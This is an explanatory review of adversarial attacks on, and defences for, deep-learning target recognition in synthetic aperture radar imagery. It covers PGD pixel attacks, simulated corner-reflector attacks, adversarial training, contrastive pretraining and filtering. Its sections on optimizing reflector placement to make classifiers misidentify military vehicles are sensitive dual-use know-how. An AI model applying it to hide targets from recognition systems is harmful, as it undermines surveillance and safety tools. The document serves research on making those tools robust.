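# Defenses for deep SAR automatic target recognition against adversarial perturbation

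## How SAR target classifiers work and how they are attacked

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is a radar on a moving aircraft or satellite that combines many echoes into one high-resolution image. It works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and in bad weather because its waves pass through cloud. The images are numerous and hard for people to read, so military users in particular want software to identify what is in them. This software, called automatic target recognition (ATR), takes a chip, which is a small image cut from a larger scene and centered on one object, and assigns it a class, such as a type of tank.

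Over the past decade, deep neural networks have displaced older statistical methods in SAR target recognition. Like networks that classify ordinary photographs, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are slight changes to the input that someone who knows the network chooses to make it misclassify the same vehicle. On a radar image, a perturbation can consist of altered pixel values or the effect of a few metal reflectors fixed to the vehicle. Researchers have proposed training the network on attacked images, cleaning the image before classification, voting over altered copies of it, building radar physics into the model, and flagging suspect images for a person to review. They disagree about how well each defense works outside its designers' test conditions, and much of the disagreement stems from how radar images are formed and what an attacker can change in them.

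### From echoes to an image

The radar sends microwave pulses at the ground from the side and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance, or range, to whatever reflected it. Most modern radars sweep the frequency during each pulse. The width of the sweep, the bandwidth B, determines the range resolution, which is how close in range two objects can be and still appear separate. *Principles of Synthetic Aperture Radar*, a chapter by McCandless and Jackson in a 2004 manual, gives this resolution as c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. The radar that produced most of the data in this field had a bandwidth of about 591 megahertz, which gives a resolution of about 25 centimeters.

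Resolution along the flight path is harder to get because a radar beam widens with distance. An antenna one meter long, working at a wavelength of 3 centimeters, lights up a strip about 150 meters wide at a distance of 5 kilometers. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* calculates that a satellite using 5-centimeter waves would need an antenna about 4,250 meters long to resolve 10 meters. SAR avoids the need for such a long antenna by using the platform's motion. As the radar flies past, its distance to each point on the ground changes slightly from pulse to pulse. This changes the echo's phase, meaning the place in the wave's cycle at which it arrives, in a pattern that differs from point to point. A processor that adds up the echoes with the right phase corrections obtains the resolution of an antenna as long as the path flown while collecting them.

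*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a paper on simulated reflector attacks, describes how a SAR image is formed. The platform transmits identical pulses along its path, and objects in the scene reflect them. The receiver measures the reflections, removes the carrier frequency and stores samples in a table, with time within a pulse on one axis and time along the flight path on the other. A focusing algorithm turns the table into an image of complex numbers, each with a magnitude and a phase, and a last step keeps only the magnitude. Every step before the last is linear, so the complex image of a vehicle with a reflector on it is approximately the sum of the vehicle's image and the reflector's. Attack designers routinely use this property to add simulated reflectors to recorded images.

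In the finished image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots on grainy gray ground, with a dark patch behind it. The bright spots are scattering centers, the points or short segments that return much of the energy. A smooth surface tends to reflect the pulse away from the radar and, as NASA notes, appears black. But vehicles have many corners where two or three plates meet at right angles, and there the wave bounces from one plate to the next and returns to the radar. The dark patch is the radar shadow, ground that the vehicle hides from the pulse, and its outline follows the vehicle's profile.

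The grain in a SAR image is speckle. One resolution cell of grass or gravel contains many small reflectors, and their echoes arrive with different phases, so they reinforce each other in some cells and cancel in others. The fluctuation grows with the brightness of the surface, so speckle is multiplicative, whereas ordinary camera noise is roughly additive. Speckle is not strictly random, since a second pass under identical conditions would reproduce it. A processor can reduce speckle by splitting the data into several "looks" and combining them, but this lowers resolution, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar*.

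A truck's radar image changes much faster with viewing angle than a photograph does, because only the side facing the radar returns a strong signal and each corner reflects strongly over a limited range of directions. Lemeire and colleagues simulated three-plate corner reflectors, 30 centimeters on a side, that each returned a strong signal over a quarter of the circle. In one of their sequences, a reflector had already dimmed near the edge of its range. After another 11 degrees, it had vanished and a neighboring reflector facing the next quadrant had become bright. A classifier has to learn such changes from examples, so it needs images of each vehicle from all directions.

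### The MSTAR dataset and A-ConvNet

Nearly all the research on this subject uses images from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) program. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the program in the 1990s and released part of its data. A radar built by Sandia National Laboratories recorded the images in X-band, at 9.6 gigahertz, with a resolution of about one foot. The public set covers ten classes: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armored carriers (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the 2S1 artillery vehicle, the ZSU-234 air defense gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each chip measures about 128 by 128 pixels.

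The usual experiment trains on 2,747 chips taken with the radar looking 17 degrees below the horizontal and tests on 2,425 chips taken at 15 degrees. The test is easy because the two angles differ by only 2 degrees and both sets cover all directions around the target. Each class in this split also contains only one physical vehicle, so the network is tested on the same vehicles it was trained on.

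Many researchers use A-ConvNet, a network that Chen and colleagues published in 2016. It has five convolution layers, each of which slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and it lacks the large fully connected layers that held most of the parameters in older networks. It therefore has only 303,498 parameters, compared with 23.5 million in the general-purpose network ResNet50. A small network is less able to memorize the training set, which has fewer than 3,000 chips. Researchers scale the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and feed the network a patch of 88 by 88 pixels, cut from a random position during training and from the center during testing. The network outputs ten scores, one per class, and a standard function converts them into confidences that sum to one. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022),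 A-ConvNet classified 98.1% of the test chips correctly, as many as a network with over 400 times as many parameters.

### Attacks on the pixels

Write x for the chip, y for its true class and F(x) for the class that the network assigns. A perturbation δ, an array of the same size as the chip, is adversarial if

F(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The second condition keeps the size of the change within ε, the perturbation budget, and p determines how that size is measured. With p = ∞, by far the most common choice, no pixel may change by more than ε. With p = 2, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and with p = 0, it limits the number of pixels that change.

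To find δ, an attacker uses the machinery that trained the network. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the confidence in the true class falls. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels so as to raise L. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), y)).

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ L at each pixel indicates whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign, not the magnitude, and moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

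One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xₜ), y))),

where α is the step size and Π stands for the projection: it pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues used 20 steps of size ε/10.

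Why should changes this small matter? A linear classifier gives the clearest answer. Suppose it separates two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels, s = w · x + b. An attacker who wants to lower s subtracts ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to each pixel with a negative one. Every pixel then pushes in the same direction, and the score falls by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · n · m,

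where n is the number of pixels and m the mean absolute weight. A chip of 88 by 88 pixels has n = 7,744. Take m = 0.01 and ε = 4/255, which is 1.6% of the brightness range. The score falls by 0.0157 × 7,744 × 0.01, or about 1.2. In a logistic model, where s is the logarithm of the odds, that is enough to bring a confidence of 77% down to an even chance. Random noise of the same size per pixel does almost nothing by comparison, because the pushes mostly cancel. If the weights are about equal in magnitude, the typical shift is ε · m · √n, roughly 0.014, which is 88 times smaller. (On a real chip the attacker gets somewhat less than 1.2, since a black pixel cannot go any darker.)

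Deep networks are not linear, and the linear account is only one of several hypotheses about their weakness. Others have proposed that adversarial images occupy rare pockets that training never reaches, or that the boundary between classes is tilted and lies close to the data. Peng and colleagues' measurements on undefended networks fit the linear account in part. PGD with ε = 4/255 reduced A-ConvNet's accuracy to 41.9%. With a much smaller budget, about 0.8/255, PGD fooled A-ConvNet on only 2.3% of chips but MobileNetV2 on all of them. MobileNetV2 takes an enlarged input of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives an attacker more than six times as many values to change. But VGG11 takes the same enlarged input and was fooled on only 6.1% of chips. Input size therefore doesn't fully explain the differences, and a result for one network is weak evidence about another.

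*SRAW-Attack* (early 2026) optimizes a set of control points and geometrically warps the SAR image chip around them. It is one of the attacks that work on neither pixel values nor reflectors.

### Scores and the attacker's knowledge

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a stated attack and perturbation budget, since a weak attack makes any network look robust. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies. Experimenters usually calculate it using only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so that it excludes ordinary mistakes.

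In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must use the network's outputs or, more often in this literature, build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense it must defeat, including any cleaning step or detector in front of the network. An attack computed on the network alone, before the defense is added, is not adaptive even if it is white-box.

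### Attacks with added reflectors

An attacker needs access to the computer that processes the radar data to change pixels directly. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, consider this unlikely and argue that someone trying to hide a vehicle would instead attach objects to it, which the radar would image along with the vehicle. This attacker controls only the number, position, size and orientation of the reflectors.

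To compute what a reflector would add to the image, these researchers use the attributed scattering center model (ASCM), a formula that radar engineers developed in the 1990s to describe the parts of a target. For one scattering center it gives the echo as a function of the frequency f and the angle φ from which the radar looks:

E(f, φ) = A · (j f/f₀)^α · exp(−j (4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)) · exp(−2πf γ sin φ)

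Here f₀ is the radar's center frequency, c the speed of light and j the imaginary unit. The remaining seven symbols describe the scattering center.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect in the image |
|---|---|---|
| A | Amplitude | Brightness of the response |
| x, y | Position in range and across it | Where the response appears |
| α | Dependence on frequency, from −1 to 1 in steps of one half | Very slight |
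| L | Length; zero for a point-like center | Spreads the response over several pixels |
| φ₀ | Orientation of a center that has length | The direction from which it returns most |
| γ | Dependence on angle of a point-like center | Very slight |

The factor containing x and y is the phase the wave picks up on its way to the scattering center and back, and the processor recovers position from it. The sinc factor, sin(u)/u, peaks when the radar faces a long edge or plate broadside and drops as the radar moves off. The peak narrows as L increases. The exponent α depends on shape; it is 1 for plates that meet in a corner, 0.5 for a cylinder and 0 for a sphere. It has little effect on the image because f/f₀ stays within about 3% of 1 over the whole MSTAR bandwidth. The response of a complete target is a sum of such terms. Sampling this sum over frequency and angle, resampling it onto a square grid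 and applying an inverse Fourier transform produces an image.

Peng and colleagues built their Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA) on this formula. The network's loss is differentiable with respect to the seven parameters, so they could use gradients as in PGD, but to adjust the reflector's parameters while leaving the other pixels unchanged. Because a reflector can easily get stuck in a mediocre position, they started many candidates at random places on the vehicle and in its shadow, varied the step size at random and sometimes accepted a step that weakened the attack. They limited each reflector's brightness to that of the strongest return from the vehicle. They wanted both to measure the threat and to generate attacked images for training more robust networks.

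They tested it on 1,000 chips, 100 per class, that eight networks had all classified correctly. The percentages in the table are white-box fooling rates.

| Simulated reflectors | Mean of eight networks | A-ConvNet | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53.7 | 60.4 | 39.5 (MobileNetV2) | 67.3 (AlexNet) |
| Two | 77.1 | 82.4 | 62.8 (MobileNetV2) | 87.4 (AlexNet) |
| Three | 87.2 | 91.9 | 74.8 (MobileNetV2) | 93.0 (AlexNet) |

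MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool here, although PGD had fooled it every time. A-ConvNet was among the easiest, even though the small PGD perturbation had barely affected it. Success rates were much lower in the black-box setting, where three reflectors that Peng and colleagues computed on VGG11 fooled the other seven networks on an average of 33.0% of chips.

A reflector's effect also survives blurring better than that of a faint pattern over the whole chip. After a Gaussian blur, the mean fooling rate of a single reflector fell from 53.7% to 43.0%, while that of PGD with the same average change per pixel fell from 42.4% to 5.7%. Small errors in a reflector's material properties should matter little, since altering α or γ did not change the fooling rate. Errors in brightness and position did matter, as did the cap on brightness. In a smaller run on 100 chips, Peng and colleagues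 let a single reflector be half a decibel brighter than the vehicle, and the mean fooling rate rose from 45.6% to 69.0%. Processing software usually rescales an image by its brightest pixel, so a brighter spot dims everything else.

Many of SMGAA's reflectors end up in the vehicle's radar shadow, where networks are especially sensitive. This is physically unrealistic because no pulse reaches the shadow, so a real reflector there would send nothing back. Ye and colleagues designed the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) to fix this. They kept the scattering formula and the gradient search but added a bonus to the objective that is constant on the vehicle and falls off outside it, which pulls stray reflectors back onto the vehicle. On 100 MSTAR chips and nine classifiers, OTSA had markedly higher success rates than SMGAA when only reflectors on the vehicle counted. The comparison is a little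 unfair to SMGAA, which was not designed for that constraint and had its off-target reflectors removed before scoring.

SMGAA and OTSA both compute a new arrangement for each chip, so the attacker must know the direction the radar will look from. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption by modeling the bounces inside a three-plate reflector and searching for one fixed arrangement per vehicle that would work from any direction. Four reflectors fooled A-ConvNet on 69.1% of views on average, and eight on 82.2%. Four reflectors at random positions, still covering the full circle, fooled it on 7.4%, which shows that the attack depends on optimizing the arrangement and that bright clutter alone has little effect.

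All of these reflectors were simulated, and software added their computed responses to chips from the 1990s. Peng and colleagues left real-world tests to future work, and according to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet published a validated flight test in which a radar imaged real adversarial reflectors and a classifier failed on the resulting image.

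## The case for training on worst-case images

Adversarial training runs the attack during training and teaches the network to classify the resulting images correctly. The finished classifier has the same layers and runs at the same speed as before, with no filter or detector in front of it for an attacker to get around. The procedure also minimizes the loss on the worst image within the perturbation budget, which is the same loss the attacker tries to maximize.

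### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training chips small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each chip with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by changing that chip within the budget:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ].

E is the average over the labeled chips. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD approximates the solution.

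*ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fitting robust SAR classifiers onto small, low-power hardware, uses typical settings. Each training step takes a batch of labeled chips, holds the weights fixed, and runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on the chips within a budget of 8/255. The program then computes the loss on the attacked chips with their true labels and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It discards the attacked chips and computes a new attack for the next batch using the updated weights.

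It would be far cheaper to attack the training set once and store the result. The linear classifier from the previous section shows why this fails. With weights w₀, the attacker's best perturbation of a chip in the positive class is −ε · sign(w₀). Suppose that training on the stored perturbations changes the weights to w₁. The stored perturbation now lowers the score by

ε · Σ w₁ᵢ · sign(w₀ᵢ).

The stored perturbation still lowers the score at pixels whose weight kept its sign, but raises it where the sign changed. If the weights that changed sign make up half of the total magnitude, these effects cancel and the stored perturbation has no effect. But a new perturbation still lowers the score by ε · Σ|w₁ᵢ|. If the weights are as large as before, that is about 1.2 with the figures used earlier, so the classifier would be as easy to fool as before despite scoring perfectly on its stored attacks.

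The linear case also shows what recomputed attacks teach. For a logistic classifier with score s and with y as +1 or −1, the inner maximum has an exact solution:

log(1 + exp(−y · s + ε · Σ|wᵢ|)).

Each weight now incurs a penalty of ε times its size. On average, a pixel's benefit exceeds this penalty only if its mean brightness differs between the two classes by more than 2ε, which is about 6% of the brightness range at a budget of 8/255. A strong scattering center that one vehicle has and the other lacks easily exceeds this threshold, but a patch of grass rarely does. Clean accuracy tends to suffer because the penalty also outweighs the benefit of faint cues that help on unaltered chips.

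Training against PGD should protect against other attacks within the same perturbation budget. If PGD comes close to the worst perturbation in that budget, no other attack within it can raise the loss much further. Newer attacks on adversarially trained models have tested the assumption that PGD comes close. The argument also doesn't cover perturbations outside the budget. A reflector changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and PGD training has failed to protect against reflectors.

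### Accuracy under attack

Wickramasinghe and colleagues used this method to train AlexNet, an early general-purpose network, and Attn-CNN and Two-Stream, two small networks designed for SAR. Besides MSTAR, they used FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, with five classes, 500 training images and 4,006 test images. They attacked each trained network with 20 steps of white-box PGD at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent before any compression.

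| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, PGD | FUSAR-Ship, clean | FUSAR-Ship, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57 | 75.71 | 54.52 | 42.36 |
| AlexNet | 92.29 | 75.42 | 44.96 | 39.04 |
| Two-Stream | 94.76 | 83.79 | 52.05 | 41.81 |

They did not publish figures for the same networks without adversarial training, but an older experiment suggests that being right three times out of four is a large improvement. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2021), nine undefended networks kept between 0.1% and 2.3% accuracy on MSTAR under PGD with the same budget.

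The ship results look poor mostly because the networks do poorly even on clean ship images. The attack lowers their accuracy by another 6 to 12 points. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of the dataset, including its severe class imbalance. The 500 training images are also few for a method that needs more data than ordinary training.

Training with a much smaller perturbation budget preserves almost all of the clean accuracy. In *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*, Tianrui Chen, Limeng Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five networks normally on MSTAR, then continued training them on PGD images with ε = 1/255. They attacked both versions of each network with 50 steps of white-box PGD at the same budget.

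| Network | Clean, ordinary training | PGD, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 98.93 | 26.31 | 98.23 | 84.08 |
| VGG11 | 98.27 | 7.26 | 97.94 | 82.39 |
| VGG16 | 99.01 | 8.62 | 99.01 | 79.42 |
| ResNet18 | 99.05 | 6.76 | 99.05 | 85.86 |
| ResNet101 | 97.07 | 27.67 | 96.90 | 71.29 |

These networks were trained only on PGD images, yet they also resisted four other attacks with the same per-pixel limit: FGSM, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), and DeepFool and the fast minimum-norm attack, which both search for the smallest change that alters the answer. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 90%, as expected if PGD comes close to the worst perturbation. The protection carried over less well when Tianrui Chen and colleagues limited the squared size of the whole perturbation instead of the change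 per pixel. Under that limit, accuracy against PGD was 51% to 62%, compared with 1% to 19% without adversarial training.

The same procedure raised PGD accuracy from 11–53% to 70–78% on 1,290 test images of bulk carriers, container ships and tankers from OpenSARShip, a collection of Sentinel-1 satellite images. Both ResNets also became slightly more accurate on clean ship images, with ResNet18 rising from 81.0% to 82.8%. Tianrui Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacked images work as extra training data and keep a large network from memorizing a small dataset.

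However, the protection falls quickly when perturbations exceed the training budget. At 3/255, three times the budget used in training, the five networks had almost no resistance on MSTAR. ARMOR's networks resist perturbations of 8/255 because they were trained at that budget. A defender therefore has to decide in advance how large a perturbation to prepare for, and preparing for a larger one is likely to reduce accuracy on clean images.

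The effect of a given budget also varies between papers. Undefended A-ConvNet fell to 26% here at 1/255, whereas Peng and colleagues' version lost only 2.3% of its chips at about 0.8/255. Tianrui Chen and colleagues used a redesigned A-ConvNet with a larger, two-channel input, which may account for part of the gap. A before-and-after comparison within one paper is much safer than comparing scores across papers.

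### What the trained networks attend to

High accuracy under PGD would be more convincing with some evidence that the networks had learned better features. Tianrui Chen and colleagues looked for such evidence with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score for the predicted class backward through the network, layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed to it. The resulting map shows how much each pixel counted for or against the prediction.

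Maps of each image region's influence differed clearly between an ordinary VGG16 and an adversarially trained one on clean ship images that both classified correctly. The background had more influence on the ordinary network, and the ship had more on the adversarially trained one. A PGD attack on ResNet101 widened the difference. The ordinary network misclassified the attacked images and its maps highlighted irrelevant background, while the adversarially trained network's maps changed little. On MSTAR chips, the ordinary networks also responded to background and radar shadow, while adversarial training shifted the influence to the vehicle's strong scattering centers.

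The linear formula predicts this pattern. Most of a chip is background, and each background pixel with a nonzero weight gives the attacker another input to perturb while contributing little to telling vehicles apart. Two papers support this with different visualization methods. *SRAW-Attack* used Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps from a network's later layers, and found that undefended networks focused more on the background than on the target. Xu and colleagues used guided backpropagation to trace activity back to the input pixels and found that defended networks responded to a smaller area, concentrated on the core of the image.

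The maps are selected examples, though, and none of these papers counts how often the shift occurs across a whole test set. Tianrui Chen and colleagues also point out that some misclassified images have normal maps. And the adversarially trained networks still relied on a few bright points, whereas a radar engineer would want a classifier to use the whole arrangement of scattering centers. Such networks may be easy to fool by adding another bright point.

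### Clean accuracy and labels

The main objections to adversarial training on SAR images were already clear in 2021. Xu and colleagues complained that researchers were judging defenses on too few attacks and with too few measures, so they built an evaluation framework. For the model, it measures accuracy, confidence in wrong answers, and distance to the boundary between classes. For the perturbation, it measures size and how visible the change is to a person. They tested nine networks on MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship against a range of gradient-based and black-box attacks, then tested several defenses on ResNet18.

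Standard adversarial training lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy on MSTAR from 97.65% to 86.23%. Users would see that loss of about 11 points even when there is no attack. Adversarial training also lost more accuracy when labels were scarce. With only 10% of the labels, ordinary training still reached 77.15% on clean chips, but adversarial training reached 42.76%. SAR labels are expensive because someone has to know which vehicle was at each location when the radar collected the image.

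Adversarial training uses the label twice, first to craft an attack that raises the loss on the true class and then to update the weights to lower that loss. Xu and colleagues proposed unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL), which removes labels from both steps. It relies on the idea that an attacked chip should produce nearly the same output as its clean copy, whatever the chip shows.

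UACL trains an online network q, with weights θ, alongside a target network f, with weights ξ. The online network receives the attacked chip x + δ. The target network receives t(x), a clean copy altered by random cropping, flipping, blurring and changes of intensity. Each network turns its input into a list of 256 numbers. If q̄ and f̄ are these lists scaled to length one, the loss is the squared distance between them:

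L = ‖q̄(x + δ) − f̄(t(x))‖² = 2 − 2 cos ω,

where ω is the angle between the two lists. The loss is 0 when they point in the same direction and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The attack uses PGD steps to find a δ within the budget that makes L large, and the weight update then changes θ to make L small. The label y appears in neither.

The target network receives no gradient updates of its own. After each step, its weights move slightly toward those of the online network:

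ξ ← 0.99 ξ + 0.01 θ.

If both networks trained freely, they could bring the loss to zero by producing the same output for every chip. The slowly updated target network makes that less likely. After 200 passes through the data, Xu and colleagues kept only the online network's feature extractor, added a classification layer and trained the result on clean, labeled chips.

The table shows their MSTAR results for ResNet18, in percent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The last row shows UACL followed by a fast form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack.

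| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.65 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training | 86.23 | 79.13 | 69.98 |
| TRADES | 90.85 | 80.87 | 66.02 |
| UACL | 95.09 | 80.92 | 60.74 |
| UACL, then fast adversarial training | 96.99 | 95.38 | 92.16 |

UACL lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, compared with 11.4 for ordinary adversarial training. It was slightly more accurate than adversarial training under attack at 8/255, but 9 points less accurate at 16/255. With 10% of the labels, it reached 64.45% on clean chips and 62.35% under PGD at 8/255, both about 20 points higher than adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was still well below that of an undefended network trained with equally few labels.

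The robust figures have a serious limitation, because they measure defended networks against transferred attacks rather than white-box ones. Xu and colleagues computed all their attacked images on the undefended classifier and then showed the same images to the defended ones. On FUSAR-Ship, the adversarially trained network scored 60.47% on clean images and the same under PGD at both budgets, which suggests that perturbations aimed at another network barely affected it. The test set had only 86 images, so each image accounted for more than a percentage point. On MSTAR, pretraining with BYOL, a similar contrastive method that involves no attacks, already raised accuracy on the transferred images from 2% to 29%.

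The 79% for ordinary adversarial training is in line with ARMOR's white-box results on other networks. The UACL figures are more doubtful. UACL's last stage trains only on clean chips, which could undo some of the robustness gained in pretraining, and an attack computed on a different network might not reveal that loss. The 95% in the last row would be remarkable if it held under a white-box attack, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would.

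The framework's extra measures showed that adversarial training made ResNet18 much less confident in its wrong answers. Its average confidence when wrong was above 99% before adversarial training and about 49% afterward, on the attacked images that still fooled it. The distance a chip had to move in a random direction before its predicted class changed stayed almost the same, at 1.66 before training and 1.67 after. That makes sense if undefended networks are weak in only a few directions, because training that repairs those directions leaves the others unchanged.

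More recent work has reduced the loss of clean accuracy. Tianrui Chen and colleagues lost less than one point on MSTAR, but only by training with a perturbation budget of 1/255. In the ARMOR experiments, Attn-CNN trained at 8/255 and still reached 97.57% on clean chips, so the double-digit loss seen in 2021 is not inevitable. The loss probably depends a good deal on the network and the training schedule, but the published experiments do not separate their effects.

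### Training time and network size

Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ten steps plus the weight update, each batch takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. This is manageable for a dataset as small as MSTAR, but the extra computation would matter for larger collections.

Tianrui Chen and colleagues shortened training by starting from networks that had already finished ordinary training. They suspect this hurt ResNet101's results, because the final result depends on how good the starting network was. Dropping comparisons between different chips also saves time. Two older methods, RoCL and ACL, train a network to give similar outputs for copies of the same chip and dissimilar outputs for different chips. UACL trains only for similarity between copies, and its pretraining on MSTAR took Xu and colleagues about 17.5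 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with 25 hours for RoCL and 29 for ACL. The developer does this training only once, and classifying a chip afterward takes no longer than it would without the defense.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues say that adversarial training often requires a wider or deeper network because the problem is harder to solve. A larger network is slower and needs more power and memory, which are scarce on a small satellite. They therefore train a robust network first, then shrink it to run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure.

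Pruning shrinks the network by removing whole channels, each the output of one group of filters. For every remaining channel, the program estimates how much removing it would reduce hardware use and how much the network's loss depends on it. It removes the channel with the highest ratio of hardware savings to importance, measures accuracy under 20-step PGD on a small evaluation set, and repeats the process. Pruning stops once this robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. The pruned network then goes through ten more epochs of adversarial training to recover some of the lost accuracy. Finally, the program stores the weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, which reduces them to a quarter of their size.

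| Network and dataset | Size before, MB | Size after, MB | PGD accuracy before, % | PGD accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, MSTAR | 1.96 | 0.54 | 75.71 | 73.77 |
| AlexNet, MSTAR | 228.12 | 12.50 | 75.42 | 73.11 |
| Two-Stream, MSTAR | 1.01 | 0.18 | 83.79 | 82.47 |
| Attn-CNN, FUSAR-Ship | 1.96 | 0.66 | 42.36 | 40.74 |
| AlexNet, FUSAR-Ship | 228.12 | 17.88 | 39.04 | 38.99 |
| Two-Stream, FUSAR-Ship | 1.01 | 0.24 | 41.81 | 41.29 |

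AlexNet on MSTAR shrank by a factor of 18.3, the largest reduction of the six. Pruning reduced its size by a factor of about 4.6, and switching to integers reduced it by a further factor of 4. The network lost 2.3 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy. On the FPGA, it classified an image chip in 0.22 milliseconds, compared with 10.9 milliseconds for the uncompressed version on a server processor.

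The finished network can fall outside the 5% tolerance, because the program checks it on the small evaluation set before the final training and the conversion to integers. One version of Attn-CNN that Wickramasinghe and colleagues pruned for speed ended at 70.76%, 6.5% below its starting point. The check also uses only PGD, so it cannot show whether pruning has made the network more vulnerable to other attacks.

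It isn't clear that SAR classifiers need the larger networks. After adversarial training, Tianrui Chen and colleagues found ResNet18 about 15 points more robust than ResNet101 on MSTAR, and VGG11 slightly more robust than VGG16. Of the five networks, A-ConvNet ranked second with 0.39 million parameters and ResNet101 ranked last with 42.5 million. They attribute the larger networks' lower robustness to overfitting on small datasets, and advise designers to leave out fully connected layers and use large filters. ARMOR's figures support this view. Two-Stream, the smallest of its three networks before compression, withstood PGD on 8 percentage points more of the MSTAR chips than either of the others. Even after compression, AlexNet takes up twelve times as much memory as the uncompressed Two-Stream.

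## The case for cleaning the image before classification

Purification processes each image before classification to try to remove any adversarial perturbation, whereas adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Nie, Guo and colleagues give the main argument for purification in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Purification requires no assumptions about the form of the attack or the design of the classifier, so it can protect a network already in use against unseen attacks. By comparison, the networks that Tianrui Chen and colleagues adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255 had almost no resistance to perturbations of 3/255. A purifier has no training budget of that kind, but someone must still choose its strength.

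Cleaning the image first also suits radar because many purifiers learn what ordinary images look like from unlabeled examples, and labels are the hardest part of a SAR dataset to obtain. Radar engineers have also been cleaning images for decades, because every SAR image is grainy. However, Nie and colleagues concede that the purifiers before theirs performed worse than adversarial training.

### How speckle filters work

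The standard model of speckle writes the measured intensity I of a pixel as a product:

I = R · n.

R is the average reflectivity of whatever lies in that resolution cell, and n is a random factor with mean 1. In the magnitude images that MSTAR researchers use, the standard deviation of single-look speckle is about 52% of the mean. Grass with a mean brightness of 0.1 therefore fluctuates by about 0.05, or 13/255, which is more than most attackers allow themselves. (The model applies to cells with many small reflectors. One strong corner that dominates its cell hardly fluctuates.)

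Filters designed for camera noise expect fluctuations of the same size everywhere. Taking the logarithm makes speckle fit that expectation, because it turns the product into a sum:

log I = log R + log n.

The software filters the logarithm of the image and then converts the result back. It must also correct the brightness, because the logarithm of the speckle, log n, averages about −0.58 for a single look. Without the correction, simple averaging would leave the image at 0.56 times its true brightness.

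A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average in which nearby pixels count for more. The Lee filter, an older filter designed for radar, averages strongly only where the local variation is no larger than speckle alone would produce. Variation around a strong scattering center is much larger, so the Lee filter leaves that area nearly unchanged, and it would do the same around an added reflector.

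A learned despeckling filter is a neural network that estimates either the clean image from a noisy one or the speckle to subtract. No radar can produce a speckle-free image of a real scene to serve as a training target, so developers either multiply clean images by simulated speckle or train the network to predict one noisy look at a scene from another.

### Why smoothing can remove an attack, and a target

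Speckle and a PGD perturbation both vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so smoothing that reduces one also reduces the other. In the linear classifier from the earlier sections, a perturbation of 4/255 lowered the score by about 1.2 because it changed every pixel in the direction that hurt the classifier most. A Gaussian filter with a 3 by 3 window and a standard deviation of one pixel gives the center pixel 20% of the weight, each side neighbor 12% and each corner neighbor 7.5%. If the classifier's weights at neighboring pixels have unrelated signs, the neighbors' contributions cancel on average, leaving only the center's 20%, and the score falls by about 0.24 instead of 1.2.

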